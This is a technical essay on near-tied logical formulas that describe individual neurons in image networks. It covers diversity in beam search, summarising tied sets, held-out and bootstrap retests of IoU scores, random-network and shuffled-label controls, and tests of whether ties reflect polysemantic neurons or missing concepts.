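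The field has several ways to keep a beam varied. *Finding Optimal Diverse Feature Sets with Alternative Feature Selection* (2023) summarises six, of which two carry over easily to formulas:

- Drop a description if it has the same quality as one already found and differs from it in at most one condition.
- Limit how many of the selected descriptions may use the same feature.

A varied beam might also find better formulas. Beam search missed the best formula for neuron 30 because five other two-concept formulas pushed "table AND dining room" out of the beam. If several of the five were variants of one another, a limit on repeated concepts could have kept it in.

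But dropping near-copies can hide the ties one is looking for. The two formulas for neuron 45 differ in one concept and have almost the same score, so the rule against near-copies, with a small tolerance for score differences, would discard one. The output would then not show that "outdoor garage" could be replaced by "manufactured home". A program that uses this rule should record the formulas it drops.

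*Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery* (2011) uses weighted covering to pick a small set of rules that tend to cover different examples, instead of rules that only differ in wording. The program selects the best rule, gives less weight to the examples that rule covers, and selects again. For a neuron, each new formula would tend to describe activity that the earlier ones missed. This would suit a polysemantic neuron, but the later formulas might have much lower IoU scores than the best one, so they would not be near-ties.

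Another option is to look for a different description of the same places. *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (2024) searches for alternatives that must differ from the original description by a set amount. The alternatives lost less quality between training and test data than the originals did. One plausible reason is that the original search picks the description with the highest training score, which favours descriptions that score well by chance. If the same holds for neurons, the top formula in a near-tied set may be the one whose score is most inflated.

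### Summarising a set

Nobody needs to read every member of a near-tied set to learn what its members have in common. For each neuron, a summary could give the concepts that appear in all the formulas, the concepts that can replace one another, and the places where the formulas disagree. This table does so for four of the near-tied pairs that La Rosa and Gilpin printed:

| Neuron | In both formulas | In only one | Where the formulas disagree |
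|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | butcher's shop | pink, mountain; or rubble, meat | Pink parts of mountains, rubble, and meat outside butcher's shops |
| 45 | house, roof | outdoor garage; or manufactured home | Houses, apart from their roofs, in scenes with either label |
| 70 | bed, ball pit | brown; or pillow | Brown parts of beds, and pillows not labelled as bed |
| 91 | pasture, sky, tent | none | Tents labelled as sky, which the data don't contain |

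The formulas for neuron 41 are "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop", which scores 0.0691, and "(butcher's shop OR rubble) OR meat", which scores 0.0687. They share only the concept "butcher's shop", so the summary supports a much weaker conclusion about neuron 41 than about neuron 45.

The last column shows which images to examine. Scene labels typically have few photographs, so someone could probably look through all the outdoor garages and manufactured homes in a few minutes. For neuron 70, the formula with pillows marks every place marked by the formula that excludes brown, plus some others, so the question is whether the neuron fires in those other places.

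For larger sets, a program could group formulas that differ only in one concept. Both formulas for neuron 45 fit the pattern "(house AND NOT ___) OR roof", so a single line could list the concepts that fill the blank. The program could also compute the share of formulas that are true at each location. Locations where about half are true would be the most useful for telling the formulas apart.

Xin and colleagues summarise their sets by giving the lowest and highest importance each feature has in any near-optimal tree. In a survey about coupons for bars, the features recording how often people went to bars were the most important in every near-optimal tree. The equivalent for a neuron would be the smallest and largest loss from deleting a concept, across all the formulas in the set. "Outdoor garage" would have a minimum of zero, because at least one near-tied formula does without it. This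 may not require listing the whole set, since sampling a quarter of it was usually enough for the trees.

Counting how many formulas mention a concept is less reliable. Unless the program merges equivalent formulas, "A OR B OR C" counts six times and "(A AND NOT B) OR C" counts once. Even after merging, the count depends on the vocabulary. If Broden had ten labels for kinds of garage, ten formulas might exclude garages, but that would not be more evidence that garages matter to the neuron.

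### The burden on readers

La Rosa and Gilpin acknowledge that returning several formulas makes an explanation harder to interpret. They would rather allow longer formulas of more varied shapes, although these also take more effort to read. A longer formula could describe a neuron with several roles, but it wouldn't help with neuron 45, where two details are equally well supported. Adding both to the formula would make it look more certain than it is.

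Having several formulas to choose from is also less useful than having several classifiers. Xin and colleagues present Rashomon sets as a way for people to pick the model they prefer, for instance because it is fairer or easier to use. Any accurate classifier is usable, so it is reasonable to choose by preference. But a neuron's formula is meant to describe something that already exists, and someone who picks the most appealing of twenty near-tied formulas may only be confirming what they expected to find.

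For most readers, the best compromise is probably one pruned formula with a short note on what could replace each uncertain term. For neuron 45, that could be "house OR roof, possibly excluding houses in one kind of scene (outdoor garages or manufactured homes)". People who plan to act on the formula, for example by editing images to change a network's output, need to see all the near-tied formulas and where they differ.

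## Testing tied formulas on new, resampled and random data

La Rosa and Gilpin used the same photographs to choose each formula and to measure its score. This usually makes the score too high, and one near-tied formula's lead over another may be luck. Scoring the formulas again on other data shows how much of the score and the lead remains.

### Why the winning score is too high

A formula's score depends partly on which photographs happen to be in the probe data, so another collection of the same kind would give every formula a slightly different score. The search returns the formula with the highest score, and a formula is more likely to rank first if the photographs happen to raise its score. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, whereas the score of a formula chosen in advance would not have this bias.

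Suppose 1,000 formulas would all score exactly 0.1600 on an unlimited supply of images, but the choice of images in a finite sample shifts each score with a standard deviation of 0.001. If the shifts are independent, the highest of the 1,000 measured scores will be about 0.1632 on average, even though the formula with that score is no better than the other 999.

In practice the shifts are far from independent. Both formulas for neuron 45 contain "house" and "roof", so an unusual set of houses raises or lowers both scores together. Only the locations where the formulas disagree can decide which one scores higher. For neuron 45, those are houses in two rare kinds of scene.

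In rule learning, over-searching means overfitting caused by a more thorough search. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones reported in 1995 that more extensive searches for classification rules often lowered accuracy on new data. The search guaranteed to find the best formula could have the same problem. Its average improvement over beam search on ResNet-18 was so small that overfitting might account for much of it.

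### A held-out test

The usual remedy is to search on some images and score the results on others. For near-tied formulas, the procedure could be:

1. Divide the photographs into two halves at random.
2. Set the neuron's activation threshold on the first half and use the same threshold on the second.
3. Search the first half and keep every formula within a stated margin of the best, along with the shorter formulas that pruning produces.
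4. Score all of these formulas on the second half.
5. Resample the photographs in the second half many times and count how often each formula comes first.

The data has to be split by photograph, because neighbouring pixels have almost the same activation and a split by pixel would put almost the same information in both halves. Near-duplicate photographs should stay in the same half for the same reason. A scene label with 38 photographs has about 19 in each half, but a purely random split could leave a rarer label with almost none in one half. Splitting each label's photographs separately avoids this. The test can also be repeated with the halves swapped, so that every photograph is used once for scoring.

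The test should include the shorter formulas because new data can show that a term is useless, without anyone having to choose a length penalty. A third concept nearly always raises the IoU on the images used for the search, but it can lower the IoU on other images. If "house OR roof" scores as well on the second half as the versions that exclude garages or manufactured homes, there is no reason to mention either exclusion.

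Choosing the formula that scores highest on the second half reintroduces the original bias, though less of it if the list is short. An unbiased score for the final choice requires a third set of images.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) recommends testing descriptions of neurons on data that wasn't used to produce them. But there may be no published retest of a full set of near-tied formulas.

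### Resampling the photographs

The resampling in step 5 is a bootstrap. A program draws photographs at random from the set, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it has drawn as many as the set contains. Some photographs appear several times in a resample, and any given photograph is missing from about 37% of the resamples. The spread of a formula's score across resamples estimates how much the score would vary between collections of the same kind.

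This is cheap for a fixed list of formulas. For each photograph, the program stores the number of locations where the neuron fires and each formula's hits and extras. A formula's IoU on a resample is then

$$\frac{\sum \text{hits}}{\sum \text{locations where the neuron fires} + \sum \text{extras}}$$

where the sums run over the photographs drawn. The program doesn't have to run the network or compare any masks again.

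It is essential to score both formulas on the same resamples and look at the difference. The variance of the difference between scores A and B is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

Suppose each formula's score has a standard deviation of 0.005 and the two scores have a correlation of 0.99, which is plausible for formulas that share most of their locations. If both are scored on the same resamples, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.0007, so a lead of 0.002 is nearly three standard deviations from zero. If they are scored on separate resamples, the covariance is zero and the standard deviation rises to 0.0071, so the same lead would look like noise. Comparing the two formulas' error bars also ignores the covariance.

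If one formula leads by 0.0001, the other would come first in about 44% of the paired resamples. It would take about 200 times as many photographs for that lead to equal two standard deviations. If the lead comes from a single photograph, as it might with a rare scene label, it disappears in the 37% of resamples that lack that photograph.

Resampling also identifies data-equivalent formulas. They have the same hits and extras on every photograph, so their scores are identical in every resample, whereas formulas with different masks will usually change order from one resample to another. But a bootstrap only reuses existing photographs, so it can't show what the neuron would do with a ball pit in a dining room if no photograph shows one.

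Counting how often each formula leads can mislead if many formulas in the list are similar. Suppose twenty versions of "(house AND NOT ___) OR roof" each lead in 4% of resamples. No single version looks stable, but "house" and "roof" are in the leading formula at least 80% of the time. It is better to count concepts and patterns as well as whole formulas.

### A guarantee for the chosen label

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat neuron labelling as the inverse of machine learning. In ordinary training, a program searches for a network that matches fixed labels, while in neuron labelling it searches for a concept that matches a fixed neuron. Both processes choose the candidate that does best on a limited sample, so Yan and colleagues could adapt the theory of how trained networks perform on new data.

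Let $s(c)$ be the score that concept $c$ would have over the whole population of images. Let $r(\delta)$ be a margin of error that one concept's measured score exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. For a list of $|C|$ candidates, Yan and colleagues divide $\delta$ by $|C|$, the same step that gives the Occam bound its dependence on the number of formulas. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every measured score is then within $r(\delta/|C|)$ of the true one. If $\hat{c}$ is the chosen concept and $c^*$ the one that is really best,

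$$s(\hat{c}) \ge s(c^*) - 2\,r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right)$$

The margin counts twice because the chosen concept's score may be too high by that amount and the best concept's score too low by the same amount.

For IoU, they give the margin as

$$r(\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2U}}$$

where $U$ is the number of examples in the union, that is, those where the neuron fires or the concept holds. IoU is the share of these examples that are hits, so examples outside the union don't help to estimate it.

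The theorem requires a finite list of candidates and independently drawn examples. A list of formulas is finite, so the theorem covers formulas too, but with a wider margin. This table gives the largest possible shortfall, $2r$, at 95% confidence:

| Candidates | Shortfall if $U$ = 1,000 | Shortfall if $U$ = 100,000 | $U$ needed for 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single concepts | 0.147 | 0.015 | 2.2 billion |
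| Formulas of up to three concepts | 0.233 | 0.023 | 5.4 billion |
| Formulas of up to ten concepts | 0.411 | 0.041 | 17 billion |

The examples here are whole images, since pixels in the same photograph aren't independent. Even for neuron 30, where the two searches' formulas differed by 0.0126, a guarantee precise to that difference would need about 340,000 images in the union. So the theorem can rule out a very bad choice if there is enough data, but it can't separate near-tied formulas.

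Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their bound ignores relations between concepts and that one could improve it for particular concept sets. This matters a great deal for formulas because two formulas that agree on most images have similar errors. The paired bootstrap uses this similarity, but the theorem does not.

To test the theory further, one simulation chose among 1,000 concepts of varying frequency to describe a simulated neuron that fired on 5% of the examples. The gap between the chosen concept's true score and the best available score shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, so halving the gap took about four times as much data. In another simulation, AUC estimates settled faster than IoU estimates for a concept present in 5% of examples, but much more slowly for one present in only 0.1%. Many of the scene labels in near-tied formulas are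 rare, which is a reason to prefer IoU for retesting those formulas.

### How stable single-concept labels are

To measure stability, Yan and colleagues resample the probe data 100 times and run the whole labelling method on each resample. A label's estimated probability is the share of resamples that produce it. They then add labels to a set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 results.

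They applied this to Network Dissection and to CLIP-Dissect, which finds labels with the help of a model that matches images to text. The networks were ResNet-50 and two more recent designs, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-Base. The results are averages over neurons:

| Method | Network | Share of resamples won by the top label | Labels needed to cover 90% of resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 |
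| Network Dissection | ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| Network Dissection | ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 5.61 |

On ConvNeXt-Base, Network Dissection's most frequent label won on little more than a quarter of the resamples. Someone who ran the method once would have reported one of about seven competing labels. These experiments used single concepts from a list of about 1,200. Searches for formulas choose from billions of candidates, many of them nearly identical, so formulas are probably less stable than these labels. Yan and colleagues didn't test any formulas.

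A neuron's label can change without changing its interpretation. As the number of probe images varied from 100 to 50,000, CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage", which are at least related. Another neuron's labels, "python", "reptiles" and "sculpture", were less closely related.

Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that their set of labels contains the right one. The proof assumes that the right label's true score is higher than every other label's by at least some amount $\Delta$. For IoU, their definitions bound the probability of a wrong choice on one sample by

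$$p = 2\,|C|\,e^{-U\Delta^2/2}$$

With 1,198 concepts, a union of 10,000 images and a lead of 0.05, the bound is about 0.9%. With three-concept formulas, a union of 100,000 and a lead of 0.0001, it is about 30 billion. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for near-ties. Data-equivalent formulas have a lead of zero, and more images of the same kind would not change that.

The bound is questionable even for a clear leader. The proof treats the 100 resamples as independent samples of the population, but they all come from the same photographs. If those photographs are unrepresentative, the resamples will tend to be unrepresentative in the same way. The votes are a useful measure of stability, but they don't give the probability that a label is correct.

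Rerunning the search on every resample tests the whole method, including formulas that a fixed list would leave out. For CLIP-Dissect, this adds only about 30% to the running time because the program can reuse the network's activations. For formula searches, though, at La Rosa and Gilpin's average times for ResNet-18, 100 runs of the faster beam search would take nearly three hours per neuron, and 100 runs of the guaranteed search almost a week.

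### Whether IoU detects a bad description

A retest is only useful if the score falls when a description gets worse. Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scores for this by damaging the labels of a concept that described a neuron well. In the missing-labels test, they removed the concept from a random half of the inputs that had it. In the extra-labels test, they added it to random inputs until about twice as many had it. A score passed if, in both tests, it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons.

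These are some of the results on real neurons, averaged over several vision and language models:

| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| AUC, as INVERT computes it | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

IoU also passed on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly, since its score fell in every case. INVERT's version of AUC is biased towards descriptions that are too specific, because a random half of a good concept's inputs still has high activations. A held-out test using this AUC could therefore favour the narrower of two formulas even if the neuron responds more broadly.

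These tests damage a formula enough to change its IoU by much more than the gap between near-tied formulas. For example, if a neuron fires at 1,000 locations and a formula has 400 hits and 1,500 extras, the IoU is 0.16. Removing half of the formula's locations at random lowers the score to about 0.11, and adding an equal number of random locations lowers it to about 0.09. The two formulas for neuron 45 differ by 0.0001, a tenth of the smallest change counted in the tests. Passing the tests shows that IoU can detect a seriously incomplete or overly broad description, but not that a difference in the fourth decimal place is meaningful.

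The neurons for which IoU didn't fall enough may be weakly aligned. Removing labels at random always lowers the expected IoU if there are any hits, but the drop can be tiny when IoU is already low. A formula with 110 hits and 10,000 extras scores 0.0100 for the same neuron, and randomly removing half its locations lowers this by only about 0.0008, which leaves it nearly tied with the original.

Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of classifiers, to measure how well each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU. They suggest that IoU loses information by reducing activations to 0 or 1. Correlation with the full activations on held-out images might therefore separate some formulas that tie on IoU.

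### Random networks and shuffled labels

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results from neural networks with random weights and recommends testing explanations against such networks.

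In one of its experiments, simple classifiers were trained to predict the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, a language model. The classifiers did much better than random guessing at every layer, but none of the layers was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In a similar test on parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. Much of the information about parts of speech is present in the individual words and remains after passing through random layers.

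The same test can apply to formulas. Let $T$ be the best IoU that the search finds for the real neuron. Run the identical search on $B$ controls, which have no relevant mechanism by construction, and calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least } T}{B + 1}$$

A small value means the search rarely does as well on the controls. Twenty controls are enough to reach a value of 1/21, just under 0.05.

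Two kinds of control are useful here. A network with random weights shows whether training gave the neuron its alignment with the formula. Neurons in the random network may still respond to real features such as colours or edges, so a formula for one of them isn't necessarily false. Shuffling the labels, so that each photograph's activations are paired with another photograph's concept masks, tests whether the alignment is more than chance. This preserves the size of every concept, the overlaps between concepts and even their usual positions, such as sky at the top. The best score on the shuffled data shows how high a formula can score by chance when there are billions of candidates.

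Neither control would separate the formulas for neuron 45. Both formulas contain "house" and "roof", so both would probably beat the shuffled data easily. A narrower shuffle would be more informative. One could leave those two concepts unchanged, exchange scene labels at random among the photographs that contain houses, and find the scene exclusion that raises the score most. If random scene labels raise it as much as "outdoor garage" did, the garage exclusion is no better than chance. The comparison is fair because the program picks the best of several hundred exclusions both times.

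*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also distinguishes between errors caused by limited data and cases where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Better estimates of uncertainty reduce only the first problem. When the evidence can't single out one explanation, the paper recommends reporting the whole group instead of an arbitrary member. A tie between formulas that remains in the held-out test is therefore worth reporting as a result.

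### Changing the probe dataset

A bootstrap approximates drawing new photographs from the same source, with the same kinds of labels. Changing the dataset is a harder test. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, 2022) found that different probe datasets lead to very different explanations, which suggests that the explanations don't generalise beyond the dataset used to produce them. A formula can therefore score highest on every resample of Broden but score below a tied rival on another dataset.

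New labels can also break ties that would remain however many photographs were added. Broden gives each photograph a single scene label, so no photograph can be labelled both "ball pit" and "dining room". A dataset that labelled ball pits as objects could include a photograph of one in a dining room and so distinguish the two data-equivalent formulas.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts in the probe data are often harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. They argue that explanations should use only easily learnable concepts. This gives another check on neuron 45. If a classifier trained on the same layer can't recognise outdoor garages, the neuron is unlikely to exclude them.

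Their studies with people suggest a limit of 32 concepts or fewer, beyond which explanations become much less useful. A vocabulary of 32 would also create far fewer chances for an accidental match, since it allows only about 271,000 formulas of up to three concepts, instead of 15 billion. But it would omit many things that neurons respond to.

One can also generate images instead of finding another dataset. Kopf and colleagues generate images from a neuron's description and compare the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. They tested this on 50 output neurons of ResNet-18 whose classes they knew. The correct descriptions had a mean AUC of 0.98, and random ones had 0.47. The generated images activated the neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same class, but this matters less when comparing two generated sets, such as houses with garages and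 manufactured homes.

Oikarinen and colleagues warn that evaluations based on generated images favour descriptions that are too specific. The generator produces examples of a concept but doesn't identify which ordinary photographs contain it, so these evaluations don't test whether the neuron responds to the concept in those photographs. Kopf and colleagues' main comparison of methods limited INVERT to one concept, so it doesn't show how well an image generator handles formulas with AND NOT.

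### Whether unique formulas show specialisation

Mu and Andreas counted how often the same formula described more than one of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, and did the same for their language model:

| Maximum length | Formulas used once (vision) | Formulas used once (language) | Neurons per formula (vision) | Neurons per formula (language) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 39% | 2.61 | 3.30 |
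| 3 | 97% | 86% | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 99% | 96% | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The percentages are shares of distinct formulas, not of neurons. The vision model has 512 neurons and averages 2.61 neurons per single-concept label, which gives about 196 labels. About 82 of those labels occur once, so 16% of neurons have a single-concept label that no other neuron shares. With three concepts, about 94% of neurons have a unique formula.

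Mu and Andreas conclude that neurons are significantly more specialised than single labels suggest. Near-ties could also explain why neurons with the same best single label get different formulas. "Pool table" was the best single label for 15 neurons. Suppose all 15 did the same thing apart from small random differences, and each had 500 near-tied formulas, one of which was selected by chance. The probability that all 15 would get different formulas is about 81%. Interchangeable neurons would therefore probably get different formulas too, if each had enough near-ties.

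Some of the formulas look very similar. Three neurons have "sink OR toilet OR bathtub", and two others have "sink OR toilet OR countertop". The two groups may really differ, with one responding to bathrooms and the other to places with counters, or a difference in the third decimal of the score may have decided the last term.

However, some neurons share a whole formula, which would rarely happen with billions of candidates if chance alone chose the last concept. Four neurons have "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)", and two have "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". At least for these neurons, the details seem to reflect something they have in common, although it could be a peculiarity of the probe images, which were the same for all of them.

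Two tests would help to distinguish specialised neurons from near-tied formulas. The first is to score the bathtub formula on the countertop neurons, and vice versa, using held-out photographs. If every neuron scores clearly better with its own formula, the neurons differ in the way the formulas describe. The second is to search for each neuron's formula separately on two halves of the data. If a neuron's own two formulas differ about as much as the formulas of two "pool table" neurons do, different formulas are no evidence that those neurons have different functions.

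## Testing whether tied formulas describe separate roles of a neuron

If a near-tie persists on new photographs, the neuron may have several parallel roles, as La Rosa and Gilpin suggest. They expect that describing such a neuron will require both longer formulas and a looser rule for how the search builds them, and they also mention more expressive connectives.

Length alone wouldn't be enough for the earlier example of red cars and green doors. Every permitted formula ends by joining a single concept to the rest, so the presence or absence of that concept can settle whether the formula is true. No single concept does this for "(car AND red) OR (door AND green)", so even a much longer formula can't be equivalent to it. (One might still match it on a particular dataset.)

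Most of the extra computation would come from the longer formulas. With 1,198 concepts, the current rule allows about $5.5 \times 10^{13}$ formulas of exactly four concepts, about 3,600 times as many as of three. Also allowing the shape (A ∘ B) ∘ (C ∘ D) would only double that number, but the guaranteed search would need new bounds. Its current bounds rely on exact counts for whatever it adds on the right, and it has those counts only for single concepts, not for pairs.

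### Joining the tied terms

One can test the idea of separate roles by putting both tied terms into one longer formula. In the earlier worked example, A OR B and A OR C both score 0.0667, and A OR B OR C scores 132/1,880, or 0.0702. That calculation assumes that B and C mark different pixels. If they are two descriptions of the same places, the gain shrinks or disappears:

| What is true of C | New hits and extras from C | Score of A OR B OR C |
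|---|---|---|
| It marks separate places where the neuron fires | 12 and 80 | 0.0702 |
| Half of it lies inside B | 6 and 40 | 0.0685 |
| All of it lies inside B | 0 and 0 | 0.0667 |
| It fitted the first photographs by accident | about 0.5 and 91.5 | 0.0637 |

These are predictions for a new set of photographs of the same size, on which A and B do as well as before. In the last row, the neuron fires on C's pixels at only its usual rate of 0.5%.

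The test needs new photographs because a gain on the original ones is guaranteed if B and C don't overlap. The score of A OR C lies between A's score and C's ratio of hits to extras. Adding C to A raised the score to 0.0667, so C's ratio must be above 0.0667. A OR B has the same score, so adding C to it must raise its score too.

The same is true of neuron 45, where the tied terms are exclusions. No photograph has both the scene labels "outdoor garage" and "manufactured home". If each exclusion improves "house OR roof", a four-concept formula with both exclusions will score higher than either three-concept formula on the photographs used in the search. A gain on new photographs would be informative, but it would suggest that the neuron has one role with two exceptions rather than two roles.

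Even for terms joined by OR, a gain on new data shows only that the neuron fires in both kinds of place. The neuron could be responding to something the two kinds have in common.

### Judging the concepts by eye

Another option is to read the formulas and judge whether their concepts belong together, as Mu and Andreas did for 128 neurons. They found meaningful combinations in 69% of the neurons and classed the other 31% as polysemantic. These figures have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, not counting disagreements between readers.

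A more serious limitation is that each judgement depends on which formula the search returned. For neuron 39 in ResNet-18, La Rosa and Gilpin's guaranteed search found "(pillow OR pool table) OR swimming pool", which scores 0.0466. Beam search found "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", which scores 0.0435. A reader would probably call the neuron polysemantic after seeing the first formula, but say that it responds to bedding after seeing the second.

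Sometimes two formulas differ in their concepts but suggest the same roles. For neuron 9 in DenseNet-161, the guaranteed search returned "(food OR sconce) OR patty" (0.0268) and beam search returned "(bakery shop OR sconce) OR lighthouse" (0.0263). Both formulas include concepts related to food and to lights. The neuron might have two roles, but both scores are below the 0.04 cut-off and the resemblance could be a coincidence.

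To judge whether a neuron has several roles, one needs to see random photographs on which it fires. La Rosa and Gilpin instead illustrate each formula with photographs where it holds and the neuron is active, starting with those where the two overlap most. These help readers understand the formula but can't reveal a role that it leaves out. La Rosa and Gilpin point out that random photographs would be harder to understand, partly because of superposition, their term for neurons encoding several combinations of concepts.

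### Missing concepts and their stand-ins

A missing label can produce many ties, as it may have done for the vertical-rail neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

Suppose a neuron fires at 1,000 locations, all on vertical rails, and that eight kinds of object in the probe data have rails. Each object has 100 hits and 400 extras, because most of a bus, for example, is not rails. If the objects don't overlap, any three of them score

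$$\frac{300}{1{,}000 + 1{,}200} = 0.136$$

There are 56 ways to choose three objects from eight, so 56 formulas tie exactly. Adding a label for rails with 800 hits and 300 extras would give a formula that scores 800/1,300, or 0.62, while all 56 tied formulas score much lower.

A neuron with eight unrelated roles, one for each object, could have the same hits and extras. The same 56 formulas would tie at 0.136. A formula with all eight objects would score 800/4,200, or 0.19, in both cases, and this gain should carry over to new photographs. So we can't tell from the scores whether a neuron is polysemantic or has one role with no name in the vocabulary.

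The position of the activity within each object might show whether tied formulas describe separate roles. A neuron that detects rails should fire on the rails of a bus but not on a bus without rails. But the neuron's activation map is coarse, so it may be hard to tell whether the neuron is responding to the rails or to something next to them.

### Adding labels and changing their level of detail

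The method in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* makes it easier to add a missing label. The user types a list of concepts, and a segmentation model assigns one of them to each pixel in each image. The usual search for formulas then runs on these labels instead of human annotations.

One neuron's explanation was "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. The photographs suggested that the neuron responds to shops or shop windows, but the original vocabulary had no concepts for these. After the researchers added the concepts, the search included them in the explanation and the IoU rose.

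This is some evidence that "trade name" was a stand-in, but the rise in IoU is hard to interpret. The researchers chose the new concepts after looking at photographs from the dataset they used for scoring. The new labels also change the masks of competing concepts. Each pixel gets only one concept from a list, so a pixel that becomes "shop window" can no longer count as "trade name". Scoring on new photographs would solve the first problem. Putting the new concepts in a separate list would solve the second, because the model labels the image separately for each list.

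Some missing concepts may be hard to add this way. The paper identifies visual patterns as an area where segmentation models need to improve, and vertical rails might be difficult for the same reason.

The researchers also compared formulas based on human and model annotations for 512 ResNet-18 neurons. For the highest activations, the formulas shared only 56% of their concepts. In one case, human annotations led to "CD player" and model annotations to "video player", probably for the same object. The researchers sorted the mismatched concepts by how closely they were related:

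- 4% of all concepts were mismatches that they could merge under a broader term, using WordNet, a database of word meanings.
- 8% were mismatches that occurred together in more than 75% of the photographs that activated the explanation, such as "mountain" and "hill".
- 17% were mismatches that occurred together in more than half of those photographs.
- 19% were mismatches that rarely or never occurred together.

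The first two groups, 12% in total, are differences in level of detail. Two tied formulas that differ only in this way probably describe one role, and joining their terms should add little. Separate roles are most plausible in the last group, but a missing concept could explain those mismatches too. In one example, the two formulas pointed to different photographs with very similar patterns that no available concept described.

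The user can also choose the level of detail. For neuron 19 of a network trained to recognise bird species, the researchers ran the search with all their concepts, then with only whole-bird concepts (species, colours and shapes), and then with only parts of birds. The full vocabulary gave the highest score. The restricted searches showed that the neuron recognises certain species and colours of bird and particular parts of those birds.

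Several descriptions of a neuron don't necessarily mean it has several roles, though the researchers reasonably see them as a more complete picture of what it has learned. The wing of a red bird is also part of a red bird, so the two formulas may mark many of the same pixels. Comparing their masks would show how much they overlap.

### Explaining weaker activations separately

A neuron might respond strongly to one thing and weakly to another. The usual search can't detect this because it uses a single threshold. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* clusters each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and searches for the best three-concept formula in each range.

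For the last layer of ResNet-18, the results were:

| Activation range | Mean IoU | Mean activation coverage | Unspecialised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 0% |

A range is unspecialised when the search falls back on a default formula, such as "black OR blue OR grey". In untrained networks, the search returns the same kind of formula in every range, so such a formula is little evidence of what a neuron has learned. The lowest range has the highest IoU even though it is almost always unspecialised, so IoU is not comparable between ranges. A tie between "black OR blue OR grey" and "black OR blue OR sky" in this range would not be evidence that the neuron has separate roles.

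Unspecialised activations can fall in the middle range rather than the lowest. In a DenseNet-161 layer whose activations can be negative, the middle range contains the values near zero, and it was unspecialised for 95% of neurons.

In ResNet-18, higher activation ranges often had more specific formulas. For example, neuron 455 responded to streets in increasingly specific contexts. Weaker activations also tended to surround the object that produced the strongest ones. Some of this pattern may come from enlarging the activation map by interpolation, since pixels between a strong value and a weak one get values in between. Other neurons had unrelated formulas in different ranges. Neuron 368, for instance, responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks.

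The researchers read the formulas for 128 neurons and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in the full range of activations. They caution that these judgements are subjective. The figure is much higher than Mu and Andreas's 31%, but reading five formulas instead of one could account for much of the difference. If each formula had a 69% chance of looking coherent, independently of the others, all five would look coherent for 16% of neurons, which is close to the roughly 15% the researchers found.

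The number of ranges is also a choice. With more than five ranges, many formulas repeated and fewer than about 30% of the labels were new.

One test for two tied terms, B and C, is to compare the neuron's activations on each. If B's hits are much stronger than C's, raising the threshold will remove C's hits first and break the tie. This would show that the neuron responds more strongly to B, but not that B and C describe separate roles. For example, a neuron that detects rails might respond more strongly to a fire escape than to a cradle because the fire escape's rails are larger.

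### Tracing the inputs from earlier layers

Another approach is to look at what causes the neuron to fire in each case. A neuron's value before its activation function is a weighted sum of values from the layer below:

$$z = b + \sum_i w_i a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is an input, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. Each product $w_i a_i$ is the contribution of one input. One can check whether B and C activate the neuron through the same inputs by recording these contributions every time it fires.

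For a rail detector, inputs that respond to vertical edges should contribute most for cradles, buses and fire escapes alike. For a neuron that responds to castles and bathrooms, inputs that respond to stone textures might contribute most in castles and those that respond to tiles in bathrooms, so the contributions would form two groups. Comparing contributions could therefore distinguish a missing concept from polysemanticity when the formulas' scores don't.

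Dreyer and colleagues (2024) split polysemantic neurons into purer features by identifying the circuit relevant to each feature, meaning the part of the earlier layers that produces it. One could adapt this to tied formulas by checking whether the circuits for B and C differ.

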